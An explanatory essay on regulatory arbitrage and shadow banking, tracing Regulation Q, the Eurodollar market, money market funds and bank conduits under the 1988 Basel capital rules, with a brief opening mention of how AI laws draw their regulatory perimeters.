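# Regulatory arbitrage and shadow banking, and what they imply for AI rules

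## Why regulated activity moves to unregulated firms

Regulatory arbitrage means changing the legal form, location or owner of an activity, but not its economic substance, so that lighter rules apply. Finance has a long record of it. Since the 1930s governments have regulated banks strictly, and bank-like lending has repeatedly grown up in firms outside those rules. Economists call this shadow banking, meaning bank-like credit that is funded with short-term or redeemable money and provided outside the banks, without their insurance and supervision. Official bodies prefer the wider term non-bank financial intermediation, which covers all financing by institutions other than banks, including investment funds, insurers and pension funds.

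Any such rule has a regulatory perimeter, the line between the firms, products or activities it covers and those it does not. Lawmakers have drawn the perimeters of recent artificial intelligence laws by the amount of computation used to train a model, by the definition of a model, or by the size or name of a developer. How far the financial record is a guide to those laws depends on why activity moved in finance, an explanation that starts with banks.

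### What a bank does, and the bargain it lives under

A retail bank turns short-term deposits into long-term loans, which is the standard example of maturity transformation (Arseneau, Brang and colleagues, 2022, *A Macroprudential Perspective on the Regulatory Boundaries of U.S. Financial Assets*). This gives savers ready access to their money and lets a borrower count on a twenty-year mortgage, but it also leaves the bank open to a run.

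Suppose a bank holds $100 of loans, funded by $92 of deposits and $8 of shareholders' money. If it can hold the loans until they are repaid, everyone gets their money back. But if all the depositors ask for their money this week, the bank has to sell the loans quickly, perhaps for only $85. That is less than it owes depositors, so the first to withdraw are paid in full and the last get nothing. A depositor who expects others to withdraw therefore has reason to withdraw first, even if she thinks the loans are sound, and a rumour can bring down a bank that would otherwise have repaid everyone. The harm extends well beyond depositors. Mahmood (2024), in *The Long and Short of U.S. Bank Regulations*, cites research in which systemic banking crises reduced output and employment two to four times as much as other financial crises.

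Governments deal with runs by protecting banks and regulating them in return. The state insures deposits, so depositors have no reason to rush to withdraw their money, and the central bank stands ready to lend against sound loans, so the bank need not dump them at $85. But insured depositors also have no reason to care what the bank does with their money, so the state sends supervisors and sets a capital requirement. This is the minimum share of its risk-weighted assets that a bank must fund with shareholders' money (safer assets count for less). Capital absorbs losses first, so in the example the loans can lose 8% of their value before depositors or their insurer lose anything.

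In *Technological and Regulatory Forces in the Developing Fusion of Financial-Services Competition* (1984), the economist Edward Kane proposed treating regulation as part of the price of deposit insurance. American deposit insurers at the time charged every bank the same explicit premium, one twelfth of one percent of deposits, however risky the bank was. Capital requirements and penalties for risk-taking were the implicit part of the premium. On this reading, a firm that leaves the regulated sector stops paying for protection and, at least on paper, gives it up.

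### The boundary problem

Charles Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, gave the standard account of why firms and their customers move outside the regulated perimeter. An effective rule puts firms inside the perimeter at a disadvantage to those just outside, so business moves to the outsiders. The appendix to *The fundamental principles of financial regulation*, a report by a group of economists on the crisis that began in 2007, explains the mechanism in detail. The rule keeps banks from doing what they would otherwise choose to do, which usually lowers their return on capital and makes returns just outside the perimeter look better. Customers and investors move there, and the banks open connected businesses there to keep them. The appendix adds that if nobody is trying to get round a rule, it may be having no effect.

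Regulatory arbitrage can persist because trading does not close the price gap it exploits, as *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy 2019) shows. Usually, when the same thing sells at two prices, traders buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one until the prices meet. But a gap created by a rule lasts until somebody changes the rule. Suppose an institution owns a $100 share and must hold capital against it at a cost of $1, while a derivative with the same economic effect has a capital cost of only 50 cents. The position costs $101 as a share and $100.50 as a derivative.

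In good times, money moves gradually across the regulatory perimeter to unprotected firms for a slightly better return. The danger comes in a panic, when creditors of those firms move their money to protected ones, and the unprotected firms have to sell assets at whatever price they can get. According to the appendix, a boundary with heavier constraints on one side "almost guarantees" this cycle of slow outflow and sudden reversal. The boundary therefore matters most in a crisis, when the authorities also find it hardest to defend.

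Britain had a case of this in 1973. Controls on the main banks, which were only partly regulatory, had pushed much property lending to "fringe banks" that financed themselves in the wholesale money market. When the property market collapsed that autumn, the fringe banks began to fail. The Bank of England organised a rescue, known as the Lifeboat, for the better ones, even though they were outside the regulatory perimeter. The Bank had found that it could not let them fail, so the authorities extended the perimeter to all banks in the Banking Act of 1979.

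One could try to abolish the boundary by regulating every financial firm alike, or by regulating none. According to the appendix, the first is incompatible with a market economy and the second is politically and socially unacceptable. Even without regulation, a boundary of sorts would remain between cash, which cannot default, and deposits, which can.

### Kane's cycle

Goodhart's argument concerns a single rule, but Kane had already described what happens over a series of them. In *Accelerating Inflation, Technological Innovation, and the Decreasing Effectiveness of Banking Regulation*, Kane (1981) explained the changes in American banking in the 1960s and 1970s through what he called the regulatory dialectic, in which the authorities impose a rule, firms find a way around it, the authorities write a new rule, and firms look for a way around that one. His central claim is that bank managers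 adapt faster than the agencies that oversee them, and that the lag grows when technology and markets are changing quickly. Kane (1984) attributes the lag to incentives, because the political appointees who run the agencies have short horizons and political constraints that profit-seeking managers lack.

Three decades later, Kane was even more pessimistic. In *The Inevitability of Shadowy Banking* (2013), he argued that the contest between regulators and firms never settles, and that regulators will always be "outcoached, outgunned, and playing from behind". He also observed that authorities are reluctant to undo an innovation once many firms use it, so a workaround that spreads quickly is likely to survive.

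Mahmood sorted 50 American banking laws, from 1927 to 2018, into those that tightened the government's control over banks and those that loosened it, and built an index from the number of newspaper articles that mentioned each kind. Bursts of tightening came after the Depression, after the savings-and-loan failures of the 1980s and after the crisis of 2007–09. Calm followed, then loosening, and a new crisis came within five to ten years of each main round of loosening. This pattern supports Kane's view that rules are responses to events. It does not show firms avoiding rules, since legislatures did the loosening. It also rests on a handful of crises, and about a third of the articles concern one law, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010.

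### When leaving pays

Neither Goodhart's argument nor Kane's implies that everything moves. Kane's 2013 paper notes that firms start to use a gap once the benefit of escape outweighs the cost of arranging it. Adding what a firm loses by going gives the condition on which the rest of this history turns:

*cost saved by leaving > cost of moving + value of the protections given up*

The bank in the earlier example has $100 of loans and an 8% capital requirement. If its shareholders expect 10% a year and its lenders 4%, funding the loans entirely with debt would cost $4.00 a year. Under the requirement, the bank pays $0.80 on $8 of equity and $3.68 on $92 of debt, for a total of $4.48. The rule therefore costs at most $0.48 a year, which is $8 times the six-point gap between the two rates.

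That saving is a maximum, because an unregulated firm cannot in practice run on debt alone. If its lenders insist on $3 of equity per $100 of loans, leaving the regulated sector saves only $0.30.

The figures here for the cost of leaving are invented but plausible. Setting up and running an outside vehicle costs 10 cents a year per $100 of loans. Its lenders, who have no deposit insurance, want about 20 cents more than a bank's depositors would, which brings the total to 30 cents. A saving of 48 cents is therefore enough to move the loans, while a saving of 30 would only cover the cost. In a panic, those same lenders may want two percentage points more, or may refuse to lend at any rate. The protections are then worth far more than the rule costs, and everybody wants to return to the regulated sector. Goodhart's reversal can therefore happen without any change in the rule, because the protection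 has become more valuable.

### The Modigliani-Miller objection

The 48 cents figure assumes that shareholders want a 10% return however the bank is funded, which many economists reject. Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, under ideal conditions, a firm's mix of debt and equity does not affect its total cost of funds. *An Analysis of the Impact of "Substantially Heightened" Capital Requirements* (Kashyap, Stein and Hanson, 2010) applies this argument to banks. Equity is expensive because it is risky, and it is risky largely because so much debt ranks ahead of it. When a bank has more equity, that equity is safer, so shareholders should accept a lower return. In the ideal case, the lower return exactly offsets the cost of using more equity, and the capital requirement costs the bank nothing.

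In practice, companies can deduct interest from taxable profit but not dividends, so they lose a tax advantage on each dollar of debt they replace with equity. Kashyap and colleagues estimate that one extra percentage point of capital raises loan rates by 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), assuming that tax is the only difference and that equity replaces long-term debt. The estimate rises to 3.5 basis points if equity replaces short-term debt, for which investors pay a premium because it is safe and liquid. For the eight points in the example, that comes to 20 to 28 cents instead of 48, so with the invented moving costs above, the loans would stay where they are.

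Government guarantees make capital requirements more costly for a bank's shareholders. If creditors expect the state to rescue them, they lend at low interest rates even to a thinly capitalised bank, and the bank loses part of that subsidy whenever it replaces debt with equity. The shareholders' loss is not a cost to society, because taxpayers were carrying the risk.

Higher capital requirements also burden banks most just after a sudden increase. A bank that must raise equity quickly has to sell shares, and investors tend to take a share sale as a sign that the managers think the shares are overpriced. Kashyap and colleagues therefore expect a bank whose minimum capital requirement jumps from 8% to 12% to cut its lending before it issues stock, whereas a bank with years to comply can build up the capital from profits.

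Although the permanent burden looks small, Kashyap and colleagues still expected lending to migrate because of competition. A car maker can survive more expensive finance if its engineering or brand is good. But for many kinds of lending, cheap funding is a bank's main advantage, and a bank whose funds cost 20 basis points more than a rival's may lose most of its business. The Clearing House Association, which large banks own, paid for this research. The warning about migration suited the sponsor, but the estimate of a small effect on loan rates is more credible because it undercut the banks' argument at the time that higher requirements would be costly.

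In *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, Manela (2016) describes work with Roni Kisin that uses banks' behavior to estimate how much capital requirements cost them. Before 2007, a bank could lower its required capital by guaranteeing the debt of conduits, separate vehicles that held loans off its balance sheet. A profit-seeking bank would use this loophole until the last dollar of relief cost as much as it saved, so the cost of using the loophole can be used to estimate the cost of the requirement. For the 18 American banking groups that used it, which held about half of all US bank assets, raising required tier 1 (core) capital by one percentage point would have cost about $220 million a year in total, or 0.4% of an average bank's profits. An upper bound, using a deliberately inflated cost, is about ten times as high.

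Manela suggests that the burden of capital rules was small because banks could avoid them cheaply, not because the rules themselves are nearly painless. On these estimates, regulators would have had to raise the requirement by ten points to get one more point of true capital. A low measured cost is therefore partly a result of activity moving outside the rules, and doesn't show that little has moved.

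### Five ways of moving

Firms have found many particular routes across the perimeter, but nearly all belong to one of five types.

1. *Change the product.* Partnoy's derivative in place of a share is an example. Another is the sweep account, with which American banks got round a ban on paying interest on checking deposits by moving idle balances into something that did pay interest.
2. *Use another entity.* The bank keeps the business but puts it in a subsidiary, an affiliate or a nominally independent vehicle such as a conduit. The risk may not go with it. A bank that cannot afford, for the sake of its name, to let the vehicle fail has not got rid of anything.
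3. *Change country.* Goodhart and Lastra (2010), in *Border problems*, treat the border between states as a second porous boundary beside the one between regulated and unregulated firms. A borrower facing a national cap on mortgage size can take the loan from a bank abroad. The home regulator does not always mind: when foreign banks financed Canary Wharf, the London office development, British bank regulators felt relief.
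4. *Choose another supervisor.* Kane counted as many as 120 combinations of charter type and chartering authority open to an American deposit institution in 1984, if it was free to choose its location. Agencies competed to attract institutions, which kept any one of them from becoming much stricter than the rest.
5. *Stay under a size limit.* Where a rule starts at a certain size, firms cluster just below it. The same trick works for getting protection as for escaping rules. Deposit brokers in the 1980s cut large fortunes into $100,000 pieces, the insured maximum, and spread them over many banks. A later clearing service, CDARS, let one depositor obtain up to $50 million of cover, and by 2013 more than 3,000 institutions had joined it.

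The five methods differ a good deal in cost. Setting up a new vehicle takes lawyers and perhaps a credit line, while a firm may be able to stay under a threshold just by limiting its activity. Fixed costs also favour large firms, which can spread them over more business.

### Telling arbitrage from drift

Everything in that list can be lawful. Kane separates avoidance, which follows the words of a rule while defeating its purpose, from evasion, which breaks the rule. Partnoy objects to legal scholars' habit of calling regulatory arbitrage "perfectly legal" without inquiring further. He would ask what the parties intended and whether they could reasonably believe that their transaction deserved the lighter treatment. His test is sensible for judging conduct, but Kane's older distinction is more useful for predicting where activity goes, because enforcement can stop evasion, while avoidance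 continues until somebody rewrites the rule.

Drift is growth outside the perimeter for reasons unrelated to the rule, such as new technology or new demand. In practice it mixes with arbitrage, as a numerical example from Kane (1984) shows. A rule forbids firms to combine two products. Making the products together costs 8, making them separately costs 10, and getting round the ban costs 3. Combining them would therefore cost 11 in total, so firms obey the ban. Then computers cut the cost of joint production to 7 and the cost of avoidance to 2. The total falls to 9, and firms get round the ban even though it hasn't changed. Both the rule and the computers caused this, since neither would have led to avoidance alone.

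Some evidence can still separate movement caused by a rule from drift that would have happened anyway. If the rule is the cause, activity should move when the rule changes, and the firms under the most pressure from it should move furthest. Contracts should have features that make commercial sense only because of the rule, and firms should bunch just below any threshold. If the cause is drift, the same movement should appear equally in countries that never had the rule.

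*Securitization Without Risk Transfer* (Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez, 2012) provides two of these kinds of evidence for the conduits, through which banks had securitised $1.3 trillion of assets. Banks with less capital made more use of guarantees that reduced their capital requirements but still let outside investors turn to the bank for repayment. The pattern across banks is only suggestive on its own, because weak banks may differ from strong ones in other ways. The form of the guarantees is harder to explain without arbitrage, because meeting growing demand for such securities would not require a contract that lowers the capital requirement and leaves the risk with the bank.

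Most people look at totals, which are much less informative. Arseneau and colleagues at the Federal Reserve sorted the assets of American financial institutions from 1980 to 2020 by whether a prudential regulator (one concerned with the soundness of firms) oversaw the holder. They counted all financial assets, not only credit. The unregulated share stayed near 35% until the late 1990s and then fell to about 25%, which on its face suggests that activity has been moving into regulated firms.

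But much depends on which firms count as regulated. Arseneau and colleagues include money market funds and other mutual funds, because the securities regulator oversees them, and exclude pension funds. They had no separate data on hedge funds or private equity. They count issuers of asset-backed securities as unregulated until the end of 2016, when new rules began to apply to them, and as regulated afterwards, so part of the late decline in the unregulated share comes from reclassification. Within the regulated group, the share of assets held by banks and other depository institutions fell from roughly two thirds in the early 1980s to about one third, and funds and broker-dealers came to hold more than the banks did. Much of that business was no longer subject to bank rules, but Arseneau and colleagues still count it as regulated.

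The timing of the swings fits Goodhart's argument better than the trend does. In the first twenty years of the data, the unregulated share tended to fall, relative to its trend, when credit boomed (a correlation of −0.67). In the last twenty, it tended to rise with credit (0.40), most notably before 2008. In the pandemic of 2020, assets at regulated institutions jumped while those at unregulated ones barely changed, as one would expect if investors were moving money to safety, although rescue measures by the Treasury and the Federal Reserve make that quarter hard to interpret. Arseneau and colleagues make no causal claim, and their figures could not support one, because the totals don't show whether firms in a growing unregulated sector are escaping a rule or meeting new demand.

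## Interest-rate ceilings, the Eurodollar market and the first money market funds, 1933–1986

The American ceilings on deposit interest give clearer evidence of causation than those totals do, because a ceiling is a single number that we can compare with the market rate to see when it cost depositors money. If the ceilings drove money out of banks, the money should have left when the market rate was far above the ceiling and stayed when the gap was narrow.

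Congress created the limits on deposit interest in the Banking Act of 1933. The Act banned interest on demand deposits, such as checking account balances, which customers can withdraw at any time. It also directed the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to set maximum rates for savings and time deposits, which customers usually leave in place for longer. The Federal Reserve did so in Regulation Q, and the name came to stand for the whole system of limits.

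### What the ceilings were meant to prevent

Federal Reserve History's *Interest Rate Controls (Regulation Q)* (2025) traces the ceilings to an influential theory of the Depression. According to this theory, banks in the 1920s bid against one another for deposits, then bought poor securities to earn the interest they had promised. Deposit insurance, which Congress introduced at the same time, added to the worry that banks would take too much risk.

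The outright ban on demand deposit interest was aimed instead at the spare cash that small country banks kept on deposit with large New York banks, which paid interest on it. Critics such as Senator Carter Glass thought that this drained money from the countryside into stock speculation. Sudden withdrawals of these balances had also at times left New York short of funds. Historians have since doubted that interest was the main problem. Most banks had few or no branches and so could not spread their risks, and many had not joined the Federal Reserve and could not borrow from it in an emergency.

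For thirty years the ceilings made little difference, because market rates were lower. In 1936 Treasury bills (short-term government debt) generally paid less than 0.25%, while a bank could pay 2.5% on savings. In 1955 bills paid 1.75% and the savings ceiling was still 2.5%. But by 1966 the Treasury was paying nearly 5%, and the Federal Reserve had to keep raising the ceiling to stop money from leaving the banks.

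After one such increase, in late 1965, many large banks moved at once to the new maximum and drew deposits away from savings and loan associations, mortgage lenders that were grouped with savings banks as "thrifts". Mortgage credit became scarce in 1966. That September, Congress responded by putting thrifts under ceilings too, slightly higher than those for banks so that savings would still flow to housing. A rule designed to stop banks from taking risks had become a way of directing cheap money to mortgages, and the housing lobby would defend it.

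Banks and thrifts also competed in ways the ceilings did not cover. They gave new depositors toasters and umbrellas and provided checking services below cost, which amounted to interest in kind. Savings banks invented the NOW account, a savings account whose "negotiable orders of withdrawal" worked much like checks, so customers could earn interest on money they used for payments.

### A deposit goes to London and comes back

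Large depositors could earn more than the ceiling allowed by holding Eurodollars. A Eurodollar is a dollar deposit at a bank office outside the United States, regardless of who owns it or the bank's nationality. Suppose, for illustration, that a company holds $1 million in a certificate of deposit (a fixed-term deposit) at a New York bank, where the ceiling is 6%, while dollar deposits in London pay 9%.

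1. When the certificate matures, the company moves the $1 million to the London branch of the same bank, which pays it 9%. The ceiling does not apply, because the deposit is a debt of an office abroad.
2. The London branch lends the $1 million to its head office in New York.
3. The head office lends the money to American customers, as before. It now owes the $1 million to its own branch and not to a depositor, so until 1969 it did not have to hold reserves against it.

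The bank still owes the company $1 million and still has $1 million to lend in New York. Only the location of the debt has changed. The economist Milton Friedman mocked newspaper reports that American banks had "borrowed back" dollars that had piled up abroad, as if ships were carrying the notes across the Atlantic. In *The Euro-Dollar Market* (1969), he attributed most of the market to "a bookkeeper's pen".

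Friedman argued that Eurodollar banks, like other banks, lend most of what they take in. In his example, a sheik moves $1 million from New York to a London bank, which keeps $100,000 in reserve and lends $900,000 to a British firm. The firm buys Russian timber, and the Russians deposit the $900,000 at a second London bank. Eurodollar deposits have grown by $1.9 million, although only $1 million left New York. An official whom Friedman heard speak put the whole market at about $30 billion, so that figure overstates how much money had left American banks.

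The Federal Reserve closed part of the gap in the autumn of 1969 by requiring banks to hold reserves of 10% against borrowing from their foreign branches above that May's level. Reserves earned no interest, so a bank that borrowed $100 at 10%, about the going rate that year, could lend only $90 of it, which raised its effective borrowing cost to 11.1%.

Borrowing through the branches stopped growing soon afterwards and fell steeply in 1970. The reserve rule was not the only cause. Market rates were also falling, and in June 1970 the Federal Reserve suspended the ceiling on large short-term certificates of deposit, so banks could again bid for the same money at home. The Federal Reserve later raised the reserve requirement to 20% and then, in 1973, cut it to 8%. A Federal Reserve press release, *Change in reserve requirements to make it more attractive for member banks* (1978), announced a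 further revision, this time to encourage the Eurodollar borrowing that the authorities had been discouraging nine years earlier.

### How much of the Eurodollar market Regulation Q explains

The Eurodollar market began before the American interest-rate ceiling started to bind in the 1960s, which suggests that the ceiling did not create it. An older account dated the market to 1957, when Britain restricted the use of sterling to finance trade between other countries and London's banks turned to dollars to keep the business. Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London* (1998), used archives to show that the deposits began with the Midland Bank in mid-1955.

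Midland borrowed dollars largely because of conditions in Britain. Credit was tight, and a cartel agreement kept the large British banks from bidding for one another's retail deposits. According to a retelling of Schenk's research in Popula, an online magazine, savers were moving money out of bank deposits that paid a little over 2% and into Treasury bills that paid more than 4%, and banks had to pay 4.5% to replace that money by borrowing from the Bank of England. Midland could borrow dollars for 30 days at 1.875%. It exchanged them for pounds and agreed in advance on a price for buying the dollars back. Even with the cost of that agreement, this was cheaper than borrowing pounds from the Bank of England.

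Regulation Q played a small part even in 1955. Its ceiling on savings deposits did not bind that year, but its ceiling on time deposits of less than 90 days was only 1%, so holders of dollars had good reason to accept the 1.875% that Midland offered.

The market also developed for reasons that had little to do with American ceilings. Soviet banks wanted to hold dollars where Washington could not seize them, because the United States had impounded Russian holdings during the Second World War. Friedman credits these banks with the first substantial deposits after the war. *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022) argues that Italian banks also entered the market early, because foreigners' deposits in foreign currency carried no reserve requirement in Italy. The same article cites the historian Gary Burn, who saw the London market as an attempt by the City's financial elite to rebuild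 a system largely independent of the state. The Bank of England's *The euro-currency business of banks in London* (1970) attributes some of the market's later growth to the freer movement of European currencies after 1958.

American policy explains much more of the Eurodollar market's growth in the 1960s than of its origin. Friedman calls Regulation Q the most important regulatory stimulus, because whenever market interest rates rose above its ceilings, deposits moved to London and American banks borrowed there to replace them. He also cites Washington's attempts to keep dollars at home through a tax on foreign securities, "voluntary" limits on lending abroad and, from January 1968, compulsory ones. He thought that without the ceilings and controls the market might still have existed but would have been far smaller. This is the judgment of someone who disliked both policies, and he says at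 the outset that he will not attempt an empirical assessment of the market.

Later events support a middle position. By 1973 the Federal Reserve had lifted the ceilings on all large certificates of deposit, but the Eurodollar market kept growing. Regulation Q had helped the market become large enough to continue without the ceilings, and the difference in reserve requirements between Eurodollar and domestic deposits remained.

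### A fund for people with less than $10,000

Households could not use the Eurodollar market in London because it dealt only in large sums. Many savers could not buy Treasury bills either, because the minimum purchase from 1969 was $10,000. Most other short-term securities required at least $25,000 and often $100,000. Savers with less than $10,000 were largely limited to deposits subject to the interest-rate ceiling.

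Harry Brown and Bruce Bent, who had both worked for the pension provider TIAA-CREF, created a way around this in 1972. They set up the Reserve Fund in New York, according to Fink (2011) in *Financial History* magazine. It was the first money market fund, a type of investment fund that pools savers' money to buy short-term debt and lets them withdraw daily. Most funds soon accepted first investments of $500 to $5,000, and many let investors write checks of $500 or more.

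By 1981 savers could earn far more in a money market fund than in a bank savings account. Three-month Treasury bills paid about 14% on average that year, while banks could pay no more than 5.25% on an ordinary savings account. A saver with $10,000 would have earned $525 at the bank. In a fund that earned the Treasury bill rate and charged half a percentage point in expenses, she would have earned $1,350, or $825 more. Consumer prices rose by about 10% that year, so money in the savings account lost value even with interest.

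By moving her money, she gave up deposit insurance but gained $8.25 a year on each $100, about seventeen times the most that the capital requirement could cost the bank in the earlier example. The insured account would have been the better choice only if she expected the fund to lose at least about 8% of her money every year. A saver with exactly $10,000 could have bought a Treasury bill directly, so the fund's main advantage over a bill was convenience. A saver with only $5,000 could not buy a bill directly, so the fund gave her access to a market that had been closed to her.

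Money market funds grew when market interest rates rose. Cook and Duffield, in *Money Market Mutual Funds* (1979), count about 35 funds with just under $4 billion at the end of 1975, after the high rates of 1974 had drawn new ones into the business. Assets then stayed between $3 billion and $4 billion until late 1977. Market rates rose again, and in early 1979 the funds were taking in more than $2 billion a month. Volcker (1981), then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that they had grown by over $100 billion since the end of 1978. By the end of 1982 they held roughly $220 billion. The ceiling on savings accounts had hardly moved in the meantime, so the rise in market rates gave savers a reason to move their money into the funds.

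*Depository disintermediation and the equilibrium quantity of money market mutual funds* (1991) links the number of funds between 1971 and 1984 to the gap between market rates and regulated deposit rates. France, which also capped deposit rates, was the next country after the United States to develop money market funds, according to a New York Federal Reserve paper quoted in the trade newsletter Crane Data.

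### The one-dollar share

Money market funds competed with bank accounts, so it helped if their shares behaved like deposits. The share price of most investment funds moves with the value of the securities they own, but many money market funds kept their share price at exactly $1.00 and paid out earnings as dividends or additional shares.

A money market fund could keep its share price steady by valuing each security at what the fund had paid for it and adding the interest in equal daily steps until it matured (amortized cost). Market prices then had no effect on the share price. Bank trust departments, which managed money for estates and pension plans and were among the funds' largest customers, wanted this method because they found it hard to explain daily price swings to their clients.

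The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment funds, objected in 1977 that the method could favour investors who left over those who stayed. Suppose a fund has 100 shares, and a rise in interest rates reduces the value of its securities from $100 to $99.60. If investors redeem 40 shares at $1.00 each, the fund has $59.60 left for the other 60, or about 99.3 cents a share, so the investors who stayed bear the whole loss. A rise of about 1.2 percentage points in interest rates is enough to cause this 0.4% fall if the fund's securities have 120 days to run on average.

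The SEC at first let funds use amortized cost only for securities maturing within 60 days. The industry fought this, and most of the funds in the dispute accepted a compromise in 1978. They could round the share price to the nearest cent in return for valuing longer securities at market prices and keeping their average maturity to 120 days or less. A share would then remain at $1.00 unless its true value fell below 99.5 cents. Even this was too uncertain for one trust department, which withdrew $44 million from a fund that had agreed to the compromise. In 1983 the SEC gave way, and its rule 2a-7 let funds keep a steady price in exchange for limits on the maturity and quality of their holdings.

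Investors ran on money market funds in 2008, but the danger had been explained in print by 1978. That year, Marcia Stigum's handbook on the money market described how a fund that kept redeeming shares at a fixed price after a loss could run out of money before it had redeemed them all (Federal Reserve History, *Money Market Mutual Funds*, 2025).

Legally, a share in a money market fund was not a deposit. The 1933 Act prohibited firms outside the banking system from offering deposits, and in 1979 the Bowery Savings Bank asked the Justice Department whether funds that offered check-writing were breaking it. The department called the checks a "formality" and reasoned that investors were shareholders, who would bear losses, whereas depositors are creditors. This was correct about the legal form, but the funds did all they could to keep investors from noticing the difference.

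### Congress lifts the ceiling

Congress could have brought the funds under the same controls as banks. The Federal Reserve imposed a similar control from March to July 1980, as part of an emergency programme against inflation, by requiring the funds to deposit 15% of any growth in their assets with it at no interest. The following year, Volcker proposed permanent reserve requirements, arguing that money used for payments should be backed by reserves wherever people kept it. The funds and the SEC replied that funds were different enough from banks to be exempt, and Congress agreed.

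Instead, Congress relaxed the rule for banks. A presidential commission had recommended in 1972 that the ceilings be phased out, but thrifts and much of the housing industry wanted to keep them. The debate centered on small savers. Regulators had loosened the limits on large deposits because large depositors could take their money elsewhere, so the ceilings now mainly held down the interest paid to people with little to invest. By 1979 President Carter was calling the ceilings unfair to small savers, and groups representing consumers and retired people had joined the campaign for repeal.

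The Depository Institutions Deregulation and Monetary Control Act of 1980 scheduled the ceilings to be phased out by 1986 and let households nationwide hold NOW accounts. The phase-out was gradual to protect thrifts, whose old fixed-rate mortgages earned too little to cover market rates on deposits. But rates in 1981 and 1982 were so high that savers would not wait for the ceilings to end. The Garn–St Germain Act of 1982 created the money market deposit account, on which banks and thrifts could pay market rates at once, and gave thrifts more freedom to lend outside housing.

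The ban on interest on demand deposits lasted much longer, although after 1980 it mattered only to businesses. Congress repealed it in the Dodd-Frank Act, effective in 2011. Large banks tended to welcome the change, but small banks generally worried about it. One small bank told regulators that it depended on interest-free business deposits.

### Why the funds stayed

The new bank accounts hurt the funds, which lost nearly a fifth of their assets during 1983. That share is a rough measure of how much money had come to them only because banks could not match their rates. By the end of 1984 the funds had more than recovered the loss. Their number rose from 90 in 1980 to 649 in 1990, four years after the ceilings on savings ended.

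Cook and Duffield had predicted in 1979 that money market funds would outlast Regulation Q. They accepted that the ceilings mattered a great deal to small savers, but the average account was large enough to suggest that many investors could have bought Treasury bills themselves and preferred a fund anyway. A fund spread its costs and risks over a large pool of money, and investors could withdraw cash on any business day. Stockbrokers had also begun to keep clients' cash in the funds between trades.

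Bank trust departments give the best evidence for this view, because they could set up their own short-term pools. Among national banks, about 65% of trust departments with more than $1 billion in assets ran such pools, against fewer than 1% of those with less than $100 million. Small departments used money market funds because they were too small to run a pool cheaply, not because of deposit ceilings. Another regulation did have some effect, however. New York required so much reporting on pools for personal trusts that its banks, which held 29% of the country's trust assets, set up almost none. Cook and Duffield (1980), in *Short-Term Investment Pools*, found at least eight kinds of pool in operation by the end of 1979, so demand for pooled short-term investment went well beyond money market funds.

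After the ceiling was removed, banks still had to hold reserves that earned nothing and pay premiums for deposit insurance. Money market funds did neither, so they could pass on more of what they earned, as long as their investors believed that a share would always be worth a dollar.

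## How banks used conduits and credit default swaps to hold less capital, 1988–2007

Money market funds need a steady supply of short-term debt to buy. By the 2000s, banks were producing much of it through conduits, vehicles that held loans off the banks' balance sheets. A conduit paid for its assets by selling asset-backed commercial paper, debt that usually fell due within a month. According to Acharya and colleagues, $1.3 trillion of this paper was outstanding in July 2007, compared with about $940 billion of Treasury bills.

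Under the deposit ceilings, banks had lost business to outside firms. Conduits were outside entities that the banks set up themselves. The banks kept most of the risk but held much less capital against it.

### The 1988 formula

In July 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the leading industrial countries, agreed that international banks must hold capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. The risk weights were zero for loans to governments in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, 20% for loans to OECD banks, 50% for home mortgages and 100% for ordinary company loans.

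A promise to lend is harder to weigh, because the bank may never have to pay out. The committee wanted to cover such promises too, so it added a credit conversion factor, which turns a promise into an equivalent amount of lending:

*required capital = amount × conversion factor × risk weight × 8%*

A guarantee of somebody else's debt had a factor of 100%, since the bank could lose as much as if it had made the loan. An undrawn credit line had a factor of 50% if it lasted more than one year and zero if it lasted one year or less. The committee used length as a rough proxy for risk, and thought short commitments were safe enough to ignore. Banks could therefore write a credit line for 364 days, renew it every year and never hold capital against it.

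The table applies the formula to $10 billion of assets. The last column uses the 20% weight that American regulators had given to securities rated AAA, the top credit rating, by 2004.

| How the bank stands behind the assets | Conversion factor | Capital for company loans | Capital for AAA securities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns them, or fully guarantees the debt that funds them | 100% | $800 million | $160 million |
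| Credit line of more than one year | 50% | $400 million | $80 million |
| 364-day line, 1988 rule | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 364-day line, US rule of 2004 | 10% | $80 million | $16 million |
| 364-day line, Basel II standard method | 20% | $160 million | $32 million |

A bank could avoid the full $800 million capital requirement if it found a way to get the same result from a 364-day credit line as from owning the loans.

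### Inside a conduit

The usual arrangement had five parts.

1. A bank, the sponsor, set up a legally separate company whose only purpose was to hold assets.
2. The company bought loans from the sponsor or its customers, or securities that other banks had created. These assets typically ran for three to five years, and most had an AAA rating or were of similar quality.
3. To pay for them, it sold commercial paper with a maturity of 30 days or less, mainly to money market funds. When the paper fell due, it sold new paper to repay the old.
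4. The sponsor provided a liquidity facility, a promise to lend to the conduit or buy its assets if investors stopped buying new paper.
5. In return the sponsor took a fee or kept the conduit's profit.

This is maturity transformation, which banks also do, and investors accepted it because a real bank backed the paper. One clause in the facility determined what the bank had promised.

American regulators distinguished between two kinds of guarantee that a sponsoring bank could give investors. Under a credit guarantee, the bank repaid investors whatever happened to the assets, so it needed as much capital as if it owned them. Under a liquidity guarantee, it repaid them only if the assets were not in default. Regulators took this to mean that the bank was covering a temporary shortage of cash and that investors would bear the loss on bad assets. But banks chose how the contract defined "default",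 and they used definitions that failing assets would be slow to meet, such as a fall below investment grade or a rise in late payments above a set level.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the contract treats a pool of mortgages as in default when 10% of the borrowers are behind with their payments, and the share rises from 2% to 5% over three months. A fund that holds 30-day paper notices the rise and declines to renew. Because the pool is still below 10%, the bank must repay the fund in full, even if the mortgages are now worth only 90 cents on the dollar. The fund would lose money only if the share passed 10% before its paper matured. Much commercial paper was overnight, and the median maturity of the paper outstanding was 28 days, so investors nearly always had time to be repaid before a pool defaulted. The liquidity guarantee therefore worked as a credit guarantee, but the bank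 did not have to hold the capital that a credit guarantee required.

A sponsor knows more about the assets than a money market fund does, and it will choose them more carefully if it has to bear the losses. That is a good reason for it to keep the risk, but it can't explain why banks preferred the type of guarantee that required less capital, because a credit guarantee would have given them the same incentive.

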